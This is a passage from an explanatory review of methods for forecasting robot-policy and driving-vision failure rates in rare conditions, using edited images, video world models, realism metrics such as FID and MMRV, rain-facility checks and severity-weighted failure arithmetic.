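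Majumdar and colleagues also used the ranking to decide where to collect more data. They recorded about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions where the hybrid policy was predicted to do worst (blue light, a changed table height and a blue surface). Further training on these demonstrations raised the policy's success two- to sevenfold in those conditions, and two- to fivefold under the other colours of light and surface, for which they had collected no new data. They didn't train a comparison policy on the same amount of data from conditions predicted to be easy, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing the right conditions.

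### Inferring failure without seeing it

RoboART predicts a policy's failure rate in an altered scene without observing any failures there. It assumes that this rate roughly equals the share of frames that look unfamiliar to the policy. Under normal conditions, the prediction is right by construction, because the developer sets the threshold for unfamiliarity to match the measured success rate. But the method doesn't check whether the 35% of normal frames beyond the threshold come from the failed attempts. Those attempts might have failed because the objects were slippery, which a first frame doesn't show.

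An unfamiliar appearance can be harmless. A new tablecloth might change the policy's representation a good deal without changing where the arm goes. Some dangerous changes are invisible, and Majumdar and colleagues give the example of an object that becomes heavier but looks the same. A robot can also start well and fail ten seconds later, when something that wasn't in the first frame enters the camera's view.

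The check with real frames helps to separate this problem from faults in the editing. If poor edits caused most of the error, real frames should have given better predictions, but the hybrid policy's mean error rose from 0.10 with edited frames to 0.20 with real ones. Majumdar and colleagues note that they had only about 20 real frames for each change, against 100 edited ones, which makes the predictions from real frames noisier. Flaws in the edits may also have happened to cancel flaws in the assumption. In either case, more realistic editing alone probably wouldn't make the predictions accurate.

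The edited images had visible faults. When the editor changed the colour of the light, the shadows stayed where they were. It also edited the images from the overhead and wrist cameras separately, so a new object could have a different shape or position in each.

### Simulating the whole attempt with Veo

A later study, *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025), replaced the assumption with a simulated attempt. It adapted Veo, Google's video generator, to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would see after each movement. A video model used this way is often called a world model.

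An image editor changed the first frame from the overhead camera. A version of Veo then generated matching views for the other three cameras, so they didn't have to be edited separately. The policy chose its movements from these images, Veo generated the frames that would follow, and the policy responded to those. Each simulated attempt lasted eight seconds, and people watched the video to judge whether the robot had succeeded.

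The first test of the simulator used ordinary scenes, with eight versions of a policy, five tasks and 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions contained spelling mistakes or were in another language. The simulator ranked the versions accurately but underestimated their success rates.

They then edited the scenes in four ways, adding a coloured cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to handle. They rebuilt each edited scene as closely as they could with real cloths, toys and household objects, and tested five versions of the policy in it. They ran more than 1,600 real trials, including those in the ordinary scenes.

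### MMRV: the cost of a wrong ranking

To score the rankings, Choromanski and colleagues used the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV. For each policy or condition *i*, look at every other one *j* that the simulator puts in the wrong order relative to *i*. Find the largest real difference in success among these pairs, counting it as zero if there are none, and average the results:

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · [the predicted and real orders of i and j disagree].

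Rᵢ is the real success rate, and the bracket is 1 if the orders disagree and 0 otherwise. The measure is zero when the ranking is right and rises with the real cost of the mistakes. These invented figures show two forecasts:

| Change | Real success | Forecast 1 | Forecast 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small toy | 70% | 48% | 50% |
| Large toy | 66% | 50% | 48% |
| Coloured cloth | 50% | 35% | 12% |
| New object | 20% | 10% | 30% |

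Each forecast swaps one pair of neighbouring conditions in the ranking, so both have a Spearman correlation of 0.8. Forecast 1 swaps the two toys, whose real success rates differ by 4 points, so its MMRV is (0.04 + 0.04 + 0 + 0)/4, or 0.02. Forecast 2 swaps the cloth and the new object, whose real success rates differ by 30 points, so its MMRV is 0.15. A developer who used Forecast 2 to decide where to collect more data would choose the wrong condition.

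MMRV doesn't measure whether the predicted success rates are right. Forecast 1 is 10 to 22 points too low everywhere but still scores well. MMRV is also small whenever the real rates are close together. If five policies all succeed between 5% and 12% of the time, even a completely reversed ranking has an MMRV of at most 0.07.

### Four kinds of change, one policy

For the strongest policy, the simulator predicted that the toys would lower the success rate least, the coloured cloth more, and a new object to handle most. The real trials broadly agreed, with an MMRV of 0.06 and a Pearson correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success rates. An MMRV above zero means that at least one pair of conditions was tied or in the wrong order. If the only mistake was one swapped pair among the four, that pair's real success rates differed by 12 percentage points.

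A correlation over four points is weak evidence on its own. The usual approximate 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.86 runs from about −0.6 to almost 1. The many real trials make each point more accurate, but there are still only four kinds of change.

Choromanski and colleagues also compared the five versions of the policy within each kind of change. Predicted and real success agreed well for the cloth and the toys. Every version did badly with new objects, so there was little difference between versions for the simulator to detect.

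Success rates were again lower in the simulator than in reality. Small objects were difficult to simulate while the robot was touching them, and in one video an extra object appeared. Such faults can make an attempt fail when it would have succeeded in reality, which may explain some of the underestimate.

Watching a simulated attempt can also show why a policy fails, which RoboART's distance can't. In one video, the robot was told to put a pink brush in a bowl but reached for a banana, a more familiar object. Many of the failures with new objects were like this, so a developer could train the policy to follow instructions about unfamiliar objects.

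The simulator also found hazards. In simulation, the robot touched a person's hand when told to quickly grab a red block beside it, and closed a laptop with scissors still on the keyboard. Choromanski and colleagues rebuilt these scenes with props and saw the same behaviour. In road-safety terms, this confirmed potential triggering conditions. They give examples but no counts, so the study doesn't show how many simulated hazards were false alarms or how many real ones the simulator missed.

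### RoboWorld: edited scenes that nobody built

Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*, report even closer agreement with real trials. They used RoboArena, a benchmark for which many people test the same robot policies in different places. Starting from first frames of its trials, they ran eight of its policies in a video model. GPT-4o scored each of the 4,186 simulated attempts from 0 to 5. The policies' average scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a Spearman correlation of 0.970 with the real leaderboard. The whole evaluation took 100 hours of computing on a high-end graphics processor.

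This is strong evidence that the method can rank those eight policies in ordinary rooms. But the first frames were real and unedited, so it isn't evidence about missing conditions. To test those, Jeon and colleagues edited 175 of the frames to show eight extreme places, including a spacecraft, a mine tunnel, an operating room and a disaster site. They checked the edited images by hand and kept 746. The policies' scores in these scenes had a correlation of 0.970 with the leaderboard. Jeon and colleagues take this as a sign that the method could evaluate policies reliably before robots enter such places.

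However, the leaderboard comes from the original rooms, and nobody ran the robots in a mine. If a policy would fail in the dark, a correct simulation should lower the correlation with its ranking in a well-lit room. The correlation of 0.970 shows that changing the surroundings barely affected the ranking in the simulator. Either these policies keep their order in extreme places, or the simulator doesn't reproduce what makes those places difficult. Finding out which would require trials in those places or in a convincing replica.

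The Spearman correlation also depended on the scoring method, falling from 0.970 to 0.922 when Jeon and colleagues counted only full successes instead of giving partial credit. In about 100 attempts that people also scored, GPT-4o's scores were about one point higher on average than people's, and it sometimes reported success when nothing in the scene had moved. Its scores therefore can't be read as success rates, even if the ranking is right.

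*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) has a similar limit. Its video model's predictions for six policies had a correlation of 0.983 with real success and an MMRV of 0.002. But the model started from real first frames and followed each policy's recorded movements, so the policy couldn't react to the generated images. A developer testing a new condition has no recorded movements to supply, because the robot hasn't yet run in that condition.

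### When simulated and real success disagree

Ma and colleagues studied more broadly when such simulators fail. Their benchmark has 2,989 real recordings from eight families of tasks. People operate the robot by remote control in about half of the recordings, and several versions of one policy control it in the rest. More than 100 teams entered video models in a related competition. Ma and colleagues took 324,000 short simulated segments from the entries, joined them in groups of 20 to 30 to form full attempts, and had people judge whether each attempt ended the same way as the real one.

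GigaWorld-1 also produced simulated attempts with differently coloured containers, other foods and new table textures. The paper shows these as pictures, without success rates from real trials of the same changes. It directly compares simulated and real success on four tasks: putting a banana in a basket, putting a bowl on a plate, folding paper boxes and pouring fries into a box. GigaWorld-1's success rates were close to the real ones, but the competition models in the comparison often overestimated success.

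Two kinds of error stood out. In a long attempt, small mistakes build up until an object turns into a different object or the camera's viewpoint drifts, so a video that looks good for a few seconds can still end with the wrong result. Attempts in the Veo study lasted eight seconds, so these errors had little time to grow. The other kind occurs on contact, when the video shows a successful grasp although the real gripper would have slipped. Jeon and colleagues also saw most of their simulator's failures after the robot touched something, when objects fell apart or changed shape.

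The Veo simulator underestimated success, while the competition models overestimated it. *ProWorld* (2026) suggests that video models overestimate success because they are trained mostly on successful demonstrations, with few examples of what happens when an action fails. Adding simulated failures to its model's training data reduced the overestimate.

*DreamTrue* (2026) shows where such overestimates are largest, though it compares video models with a conventional simulator and not with real trials. Its fitted line for the baseline models predicts about 18% success when the true rate is 10%, but 91% when the true rate is 90%. Most of the models' errors came from generating successful endings for failed grasps. This is a problem for testing rare conditions because the predictions overestimate success most where the policy usually fails. The paper's own model cut the average error from 12.9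 to 7.1 points.

In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of similar scenes between which a policy's success rate drops sharply, for example because an object has moved, turned or changed size. They used conventional simulators as the reference. In one set of two-armed tasks, 95.2% of the predictions from seven video models understated the change. If moving a basket by a few centimetres really cuts success from 80% to 20%, but the video model predicts a fall from 75% to 60%, the developer would conclude that the basket's position hardly matters.

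A simulator can rank policies well by overall success and still miss a condition that triggers failures. Even the video model that best tracked differences in success between policies was poor at predicting the stage of the task at which each policy failed.

Agreement also depends on which policies the researchers test. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, warn that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that moves in new ways or exploits a flaw in the simulation. Mei and colleagues' survey describes objects that appear, vanish or deform in generated videos, so they go too far when they write that video models can avoid the expense of robot trials "without compromising the reliability of evaluation results".

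### From a table to a foggy road

The trials show that a prediction from edited images can identify a harmful change before anyone sets it up physically. They are weaker evidence about weather, because none of the tested changes scatters light, covers a lens with water or makes distant objects fade. Coloured light is the closest to weather, but it doesn't hide anything. Cloths and toys change what surrounds the object, and a raised table changes its position relative to the camera.

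A laboratory table is also too small for ordinary fog to change how objects look by much. In fog with 50 metres' visibility, an object one metre away keeps 94% of its contrast. To fade the object as much as that fog fades a van 45 metres away, researchers would need a visibility of about 1.1 metres.

RoboART's assumption might also not hold in fog. Fog changes almost every pixel, so a driving model's representations of foggy images could all be far from those of clear images, even if the model still detects most pedestrians. The method would then predict near-total failure at every fog density. Developers could test this without driving by comparing these distances with the model's errors on real foggy photographs from ACDC.

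Another difficulty is that cars must fail far less often than robot arms do. RoboART can set its threshold from 100 held-out frames when the normal success rate is 65%. If a system normally succeeds 99.9% of the time, position (n + 1)R lies beyond the end of the list unless there are at least 999 frames. With exactly 999, the largest distance alone sets the threshold, so one odd frame could change every prediction. Twenty trials are enough to notice a fall in the success rate from 65% to 10%, but far too few to measure a failure rate of 0.1%.

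The same procedure could be used for road driving. A developer could edit photographs from a test track to show standing water, record the predicted failures, then flood the track and drive a car through the water toward a dummy pedestrian. A few such trials at different depths would test the edited images more directly than another comparison on public photographs, though they would cover only the depths and lighting the developer set up.

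## Audits of image realism and coverage

Few developers can recreate a rare condition, such as a flooded road, to check a prediction of how a model will perform in it. It is much easier to check whether the generated images look real, how close they are to real photographs, and how many kinds of scene they cover. But these audits help only if images that pass them also give better estimates of performance, and the evidence for that is mixed.

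### Six methods and three judges

Ruck and colleagues edited their 40 clear-day photographs from ACDC with six methods: the rule-based libraries imgaug and albumentations, and the image editors Qwen Image Edit Plus, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-Image-1 and Flux Kontext. Each method produced 160 images, 40 each of fog, rain, snow and night.

The three judges were the vision-language models GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had to approve both the weather and how well the scene was preserved. Ruck and colleagues asked for yes-or-no answers rather than scores because language models tend to bunch their scores around a few values. Each method received about 480 verdicts.

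They also measured how far each image was from ACDC's real photographs of the condition. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, turned each image into a list of 768 numbers. For condition k, the real photographs have an average list μₖ and a covariance matrix Σₖ, which describes how the numbers vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of image x from the condition is

dₖ(x) = √((x − μₖ)ᵀ Σₖ⁻¹ (x − μₖ)).

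If each image were described by one number instead of 768, this distance would be the number of standard deviations from the average. For example, if real fog photographs average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, an image at 16 has a distance of 3. Ruck and colleagues then calculated the image's distance to all four conditions pooled together and subtracted it, which cancels out features common to most street photographs. Real photographs left out of the calculation had average distances between 0.2 and 3.2.

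The last column of this table combines the number of rejections with the share that mentioned changed content:

| Method | Accepted by judges | Average CLIP distance | Verdicts citing changed content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 94.8% | 53.7 | 4% |
| Gemini | 90.2% | 57.8 | 4% |
| GPT-Image-1 | 85.8% | 46.5 | 11% |
| Flux Kontext | 62.6% | 99.9 | 8% |
| imgaug | 26.3% | 201.5 | 1% |
| albumentations | 24.2% | 299.6 | 13% |

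Acceptance rates varied widely between conditions. Judges accepted 64.2% of albumentations' fog images but only 3.3% of its snow images. They accepted 92.5% of snow images from both Flux and Qwen, but only 17.6% of Flux's night images.

Among the real photographs, judges accepted all the night images, 99.2% of the fog, 93.3% of the rain and 91.7% of the snow. They accepted Qwen's and Flux's snow images more often than real snow, but only by one verdict in 120. The comparison is also uneven because judges saw each real photograph alone and assessed only its weather, while an edited image also had to preserve its source.

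Ruck and colleagues conclude that rule-based libraries are unsuitable for safety-critical evaluation where realism matters. However, they didn't run a vision system on any of the images, so they didn't test whether the more realistic ones better estimate a model's failure rate.

### How far the judges agreed

The Gemini judge accepted 43.8% of the altered images, against 75.9% for Claude and 72.2% for GPT-4o. It accepted 99.4% of the real photographs, more than either of the others, so it was not simply stricter and may have detected flaws that they missed. It accepted 65% of the rain images from its own company's editor, against an average of 86.7% across the three judges, so it did not favour that editor.

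Cohen's kappa measures how much two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of images on which they agree and pₑ is the share expected if their verdicts were unrelated. On altered images, kappa was 0.69 for Claude and GPT-4o, 0.45 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.37 for Claude and Gemini.

Kappa between Claude and GPT-4o fell to 0.19 on real photographs, which Ruck and colleagues take as a sign that the judges have different thresholds. But kappa is hard to interpret when nearly every image passes. Claude accepted 96.9% of the real photographs and GPT-4o accepted 91.9%, so they would agree on 89% by chance. A kappa of 0.19 then means they agreed on about 91%, slightly more often than on the altered images.

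The four editors ranked in the same order with Gemini as the only judge as with the other two judges. The acceptance rates changed, however. Qwen's was 85.0% with Gemini and 99.7% with the other two, so a developer who required 90% would reject Qwen in the first case and approve it in the second. Ruck and colleagues recommend using the verdicts only to rank methods. They had no human judges, and they warn that the good agreement between models and people in general image-editing tests may not hold for weather.

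### The conflict at night

Judges accepted 95.8% of the night images from both Qwen and Gemini. But the average CLIP distance from real night photographs was 185 for Qwen's images and 135 for Gemini's, compared with 2 for held-out real photographs. Qwen's snow images had an average distance of only 6.3.

Ruck and colleagues looked at the images on which the judges' verdicts and the distance measure conflicted most. Some of Flux's nearly black images, which all three judges had rejected, measured closer to real night photographs (distances of 92 to 142) than accepted images from Gemini and Qwen with visible streets and glowing lamps (337 to 406). Ruck and colleagues trust the judges more, because they think the distance measure responds too strongly to overall brightness and colour.

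The editing instructions may also explain some of the distance between the generated images and ACDC's night photographs. They specified an "evening/twilight atmosphere" in which objects remained clearly visible. If the editors followed these instructions, they produced dusk scenes, and some of the distance reflects a real difference in lighting. Judges could find such scenes convincing even if a vision system found them much easier than real night. Comparing road brightness in the two sets would help show how much of the distance comes from this difference.

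### Changed content and exaggerated weather

Judges gave changed content as the only reason for 74% of their rejections of GPT-Image-1 images and 67% of their rejections of Qwen images. For imgaug images, they gave unrealistic appearance as the only reason in 97.5% of rejections. Ruck and colleagues describe this as a fundamental trade-off between realism and preserving the scene.

The evidence for a trade-off is weaker when changed-content failures are measured as a share of all verdicts. Changed content is the main reason for Qwen's rejections partly because Qwen has so few rejections for other reasons, and albumentations has more changed-content failures than any editor. One albumentations snow image was so washed out that the judge considered most of the scene's detail lost.

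Ruck and colleagues also suspect that editors draw more extreme weather than usually occurs, and that this raises their acceptance rates, since judges may reject mild rain or snow. The editing instructions encouraged strong effects by specifying visible streaks and wet surfaces for rain, and snow both falling and lying on the ground. But they specified "light" fog, so Qwen's 97.5% acceptance rate for fog doesn't show that it can draw dense fog.

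Nobody measured how severe the conditions in these images are, so they may be exaggerated, which could easily distort a failure rate. Suppose a model fails on 2% of images of light rain and 10% of images of heavy rain, and the two are equally common in service. Its failure rate in rain is 6%, but a test set showing only heavy rain would give 10%, even if every image were flawless.

### FID and the prediction of scores

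The usual measure of realism for a whole set of images is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024), in *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*, explain how it works. An image classifier called Inception turns every real and generated image into a list of features. The calculation treats each set of lists as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, and compares the two:

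FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½).

Here r stands for real, g for generated, and Tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With one feature, FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. A lower FID means the sets are more alike.

Loiseau and colleagues calculated the FID between several sets of test images and ACDC's real photographs. The table sets it beside the correlation between their 40 models' scores on each set and on the real photographs:

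| Condition | Test images | FID | Correlation with real scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Default generator | 163.3 | 0.77 |
| | Physical simulator | 182.8 | 0.82 |
| | Clear photographs | 184.8 | 0.78 |
| | Rule-based corruption | 191.1 | 0.70 |
| Rain | Default generator | 177.5 | 0.86 |
| | Clear photographs | 188.3 | 0.64 |
| | GAN | 223.2 | 0.84 |
| Snow | Default generator | 164.5 | 0.85 |
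| | Clear photographs | 194.8 | 0.54 |
| | GAN | 225.6 | 0.81 |
| Night | Default generator | 180.2 | 0.85 |
| | Clear photographs | 236.5 | 0.39 |
| | GAN | 254.2 | 0.83 |

In fog, the physical simulator's images were farther from real images than the default generator's were, but they predicted the models' scores slightly better (0.82 versus 0.77). With 40 models, that difference could easily be due to chance.

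The results for night are more convincing. By FID, the GAN's night images were farther from real night photographs than ordinary daytime photographs were, yet model scores on the GAN's images correlated more than twice as strongly with real scores. A developer choosing between these two sets by FID would have picked the daytime photographs to test models for night driving. Rain and snow show the same pattern.

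The default generator had the best reported FID in every condition and the highest correlation in three of the four. Loiseau and colleagues don't give an FID for the larger generator, so we don't know whether the images that worked best in fog would also have had the best FID.

They attribute the high FIDs to differences in layout between Cityscapes and ACDC. FID counts every difference between two sets of images that affects Inception's features, whether or not it affects the models under test. Suppose there are only two features, the tint of the sky and the contrast of distant objects, and two sets of images differ from real fog only in the means of these features. The first set is off by 10 in tint and 1 in contrast, so its FID is 10² + 1² = 101. The second is off by 6 in both, so its FID is 6² + 6² = 72. If segmentation depends on contrast and not on tint, the first set is the better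 test despite its higher FID.

A flaw that lowers every model's score equally may raise the FID without changing the correlation. Conversely, an image editor that deletes one pedestrian from each picture may hardly change the averages FID depends on, but it makes those pedestrians' labels wrong.

The features may also be unsuitable because Inception learned them from ImageNet's everyday photographs. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites earlier work in which FID gave misleading results for faces because the mix of subjects differed from ImageNet's.

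Lambertenghi and Stocco tested 13 image measures, including FID, on simulated driving pictures that two image-to-image networks had made more realistic. The measures didn't consistently match the behaviour of a vehicle detector and a lane-keeping system. A measure tuned separately for each task did better, but they had pairs of corresponding real and simulated images to work with.

FID can also be a misleading guide for choosing training images. *Benchmarking the Alignment of Data-Quality Metrics, Human Judgment and Land-Cover Segmentation Performance* (2026) reports that adding generated images to a real training set worsened its FID from 2.09 to 21.27 but raised the segmentation score from 76.5 to 77.6.

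### Measuring what a test set covers

A test set can also mislead by leaving out a condition. Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation*, looked at whether generated images can fill such gaps. Besides FID, they used three measures, all calculated from the features that a network extracts from each image:

- Drift is the distance between two groups of images, such as generated rain and real rain.
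- Coverage is the radius around an image that takes in its 20 nearest neighbours. A smaller radius means that the test set has more images of that kind.
- Completeness is the share of boxes that contain at least one image after the space of possible features is divided into boxes.

For rainy driving, they took 1,000 clear and 100 rainy photographs from BDD100K. They trained an image-to-image network on other clear and rainy photographs from the dataset, then used it to add rain to the clear ones:

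| Added to the 100 rainy photographs | Drift from real rain | Coverage radius | Completeness | FID from real rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.805 | 0.086 | – |
| Clear photographs | 0.400 | 0.739 | 0.572 | 109.7 |
| Generated rain | 0.062 | 0.628 | 0.569 | 98.3 |
| Both | – | 0.623 | 0.739 | – |

The generated rain images were much closer to real rain images than the clear photographs were when measured by drift, but only about 10% closer when measured by FID. Often, the only visible differences from the source photograph were a darker sky and duller colours. Hashemi and colleagues find it encouraging that a network responds to changes people barely notice.

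However, they measured drift using features from a network trained to recognise weather, because features from an ordinary network differed too little between clear and rainy scenes. A weather classifier may rely on dark skies, which trouble a car detector less than spray and reflections do. They didn't run a detector on the generated rain, so the low drift doesn't show that a detector's score on these images would predict its score in real rain.

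Worthless images can also improve the other two measures. Twenty copies of every photograph would reduce the coverage radius to zero, and pictures of random noise might well fill some empty boxes.

For night driving, Hashemi and colleagues did run detectors. They trained one on daytime photographs and another on both day and night. They also tried a deliberately mismatched generator, trained on wildlife-camera pictures in which most night scenes are grey infrared images. The scores are mean average precision:

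| Detector trained on | Real day | Generated night, matched | Generated night, mismatched | Real night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.526 | 0.372 | 0.366 | 0.354 |
| Day and night | 0.517 | 0.411 | 0.409 | 0.411 |

The matched images predicted both detectors' scores on real night images to within 0.02. This is good evidence that they can predict scores as well as rankings, although it covers only two detectors and a generator trained on real night photographs.

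The mismatched images did just as well, even though their FID was 214, compared with 68 for the matched images and 173 for unedited daytime photographs. Their drift was also worse than the daytime photographs'. Hashemi and colleagues suggest that features of the whole image miss the fine detail that detectors rely on. The result may also be due to chance, since it comes from only two detectors.

FID and drift were more useful on the wildlife-camera pictures, where the task was to tell whether an animal was present. Images from the driving generator had worse FID and drift there than images from the matched generator, and they also gave a worse estimate of how the classifier trained on daytime pictures would score at night. Its real night score was 0.073, while the predicted score was 0.282 with the driving generator's images and 0.100 with the matched generator's. In the other task, images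 with a poor FID gave a good prediction.

### Comparing artificial rain with real rain

Test sites that make rain with nozzles can have the same problem. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements at one such site, CARISSMA, where settings of 10, 25 and 50 millimetres per hour produced about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2. That a spray system can fall short of its setting by over a third is a reason not to assume that an image editor's "heavy rain" has any particular intensity.

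Xia and colleagues checked both the rain and its effect on a sensor. They set another facility to drizzle and measured the size and speed of the drops with a laser instrument at 45 points across a 2.4 by 7.2 metre area. They compared these measurements with more than 10,000 one-minute samples of real rain, collected over a year in Zhengzhou, China.

They assessed six paths along the test lane. At each point, they compared the mixture of drop sizes and speeds with that of real rain of similar intensity, and gave it a realism score, w. They then calculated the intensity of real rain that the whole path could represent:

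equivalent intensity = Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where Rᵢ is the measured intensity at point i. The most realistic points count most. If one point has 10 millimetres per hour and a realism of 0.6, and another has 16 and a realism of 0.2, the result is 9.2/0.8, or 11.5.

The researchers based the uncertainty on how much the rain varied along the path, and widened it if the drops were unrealistic or if lidar (a laser scanner) responded differently than in real rain. To check the lidar response, they placed a dummy 20 metres away and recorded how many laser points came back from it and how strongly. They compared the results with a dataset of 728 samples recorded in real rain.

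| Path | Equivalent intensity (mm per hour) | Realism of the drops |
|---|---|---|
| I | 8.40 ± 0.95 | 0.49 |
| II | 13.19 ± 1.75 | 0.23 |
| III | 13.03 ± 1.55 | 0.25 |
| IV | 11.54 ± 0.31 | 0.43 |
| V | 5.48 ± 0.87 | 0.69 |
| VI | 8.28 ± 0.34 | 0.46 |

A single drizzle setting produced rain equivalent to anywhere from 5 to 13 millimetres per hour. Path V had the most realistic drops, but the lidar received far more points from the dummy than it would in real rain of that intensity. Xia and colleagues prefer paths IV and VI, where the rain was steadier and the lidar readings were closer to those in real rain.

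Simple statistics on the evenness of the rain also favoured these two paths, so the more elaborate method didn't change the choice. However, it revealed the problem with path V's lidar readings, which measuring the drops alone would not have shown. The study covers one setting of one facility and includes no camera results.

A similar check on generated rain would compare the generated images with real images taken in rain of known intensity, and compare a vision system's responses to both. But like FID and drift, this check requires images of real rain.

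### Checks without real images of the condition

A developer with no photographs of floods can't calculate an FID, a drift or a distance from real flood images. But the developer can first test people or vision-language models as judges on real images of rain and snow, then have them check each edited flood picture for changed content and implausible water.

The developer can also estimate a flood's severity from objects of known size. A car's wheel is roughly 65 centimetres high, so water up to the hub is a little over 30 centimetres deep. Recording the depth in every picture would show whether the editor produces mostly extreme floods. The developer could then choose the proportions of pictures with shallow and deep water.

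Another check tests whether a model relies on the same parts of a scene in real and synthetic images. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantifying Fidelity* that a driving model can give the same steering command for a real scene and its synthetic copy but base it on different objects. Their method maps the smallest part of each image that would have to change to alter the model's output, then compares the maps for the two versions. They applied it to 2,126 pairs of real street photographs and virtual copies.

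An image edited to show a flood has no real counterpart. For such cases, Safaei and colleagues suggest checking whether the map of what the model relies on stays stable as the scene changes in controlled steps. Suppose a model recognises a van by its outline on a dry road, but by an oddly bright patch of water once the street is edited to look flooded. Its success on the edited image is poor evidence that it would recognise the van in a real flood. But a changed map doesn't always mean the image is faulty, because real water hides wheels and may force the model to rely on other parts of the van.

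These checks can expose bad images, but none measures the error in the predicted score. The real-synthetic gaps in rain, snow, fog and night give some idea of that error if the editor makes similar mistakes when it draws floods.

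## From a test score to a failure rate in service

A test can give the wrong failure rate even if a vision model fails on generated fog images exactly as often as on real photographs taken in equally thick fog. This can happen when the test contains light, moderate and dense fog in different proportions from those the car will encounter. More realistic images do not reduce this error, which is the mix error in the earlier breakdown of a test's total error.

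### The severity mix

These invented figures describe one model and the fog it will meet in service:

| Fog | Failure rate | Share of fog in service | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1% | 70% | 0.7 points |
| Moderate | 4% | 25% | 1.0 points |
| Dense | 20% | 5% | 1.0 points |

The true failure rate in fog is the sum of the contributions, 2.7%. A test set with equal shares of the three fog levels gives (1 + 4 + 20)/3, or 8.3%, about three times the true rate. A test set with only moderate fog gives 4%. If the developer releases any model that fails on fewer than 3% of foggy images, either test would lead the developer to withhold a model that meets that standard.

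The mix can also change which model looks better. Suppose a second model fails on 2% of images in light fog, 4% in moderate fog and 8% in dense fog. It fails much less often than the first model on the test set with equal shares (4.7% against 8.3%), but slightly more often in service (2.8% against 2.7%). The developer may still prefer the second model if failures in dense fog do more harm.

Testing equal numbers of images at each severity is a reasonable design as long as the developer doesn't take an unweighted average of the results. With 100 images at each of the three severities, the developer can report a failure rate for each and weight the rates by how often each severity occurs in service. The weighted estimate has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. Drawing all 300 images in the service proportions gives about the same overall precision, but it leaves only 15 images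 of dense fog, which raises the standard error of the dense-fog rate from 4 points to 10.

The weights are harder to get than the images. If dense fog makes up 10% of fog in service instead of 5%, and light fog 65%, the overall rate rises from 2.7% to about 3.7%. The rate also depends on whether the shares refer to hours or kilometres. Suppose the table gives shares of driving time, and cars travel at 80 km/h in light fog, 60 in moderate and 30 in dense. Dense fog then accounts for only 2% of the distance, and the failure rate over images taken every 100 metres is 2.0%.

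Operators can also change the mix of conditions. If a robotaxi company stops its cars when forecasters expect dense fog, it removes most of the worst driving from its service, but its cars still drive in the dense fog that forecasters miss.

### From a missed pedestrian to a collision

Even with the right mix, the result is a failure rate per image, and most image errors harm nobody.

A car's camera takes many pictures each second, so a pedestrian missed in one frame may be found in the next. Suppose the model misses 20% of pedestrians per frame in dense fog, and this is dangerous only if it misses the same person in ten frames in a row, or about one second. The probability of that is 0.2^10, about one in ten million, if errors in successive frames are independent, but it is 20% if a person missed in one frame is always missed in the others.

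Real errors are probably partly correlated from one frame to the next. The fog, the coat and the wall behind it barely change in a tenth of a second, so a model that fails on one frame is likely to fail on the next. Suppose 15% of pedestrians wear pale coats, and the model misses them in 95% of frames and everyone else in 7%. The average miss rate is still about 20% per frame, but the model misses 9% of pedestrians ten times in a row.

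A developer can distinguish these cases with a generated video, but not with a set of single images. The fog must stay consistent between frames. An editor that redraws each frame separately may put the thickest fog in a different place each time, which makes errors look more independent than they would be on a real road. Using the fog equation with the same density throughout avoids this.

Pedestrians also become easier to see as the car approaches. In fog with 50 metres' visibility, an object keeps less than 7% of its contrast at 45 metres but 30% at 20 metres. Whether a later detection is soon enough depends on the car's speed. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 52 metres from 80 km/h. A car travelling at 50 km/h that misses a pedestrian at 45 metres still has room to stop if it detects them soon afterwards,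 but at 80 km/h it can't stop in time even if it detects them at 45 metres.

Other sensors may detect what the camera misses. Radar penetrates fog well, but fog impairs both cameras and laser scanners, so a developer can't simply multiply the sensors' separate miss rates. The developer needs to know how often the other sensors fail when the camera does. Even if one of them succeeds, the car still has to brake, or a human driver has to take over in time.

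The table follows these steps over a billion kilometres of driving. It uses the 0.01% of driving that Bijelic and colleagues give for thick fog, and the other figures are invented:

| Step | Figure | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Driving in dense fog | 0.01% of distance | 100,000 km |
| A pedestrian is in the car's path | Once per 1,000 km | 100 encounters |
| The camera misses the person for a full second | 9% | 9 |
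| The other sensors miss the person too | 30% | 2.7 |
| Neither late braking nor the driver prevents a collision | 50% | 1.35 collisions |

The test on still images contributes to only one of the five figures, and even that figure depends on how often errors repeat. If errors always repeated, the estimate would be three collisions instead of 1.35, and if they were independent, it would be almost zero. If all five figures were too low by a factor of two, the estimate would be too low by a factor of 32.

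At 1.35 collisions per billion kilometres, a fleet would have one collision about every 740 million kilometres. A developer is unlikely to see such a collision in road testing before release, so it has to estimate the rate from separate evidence about each step.

### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

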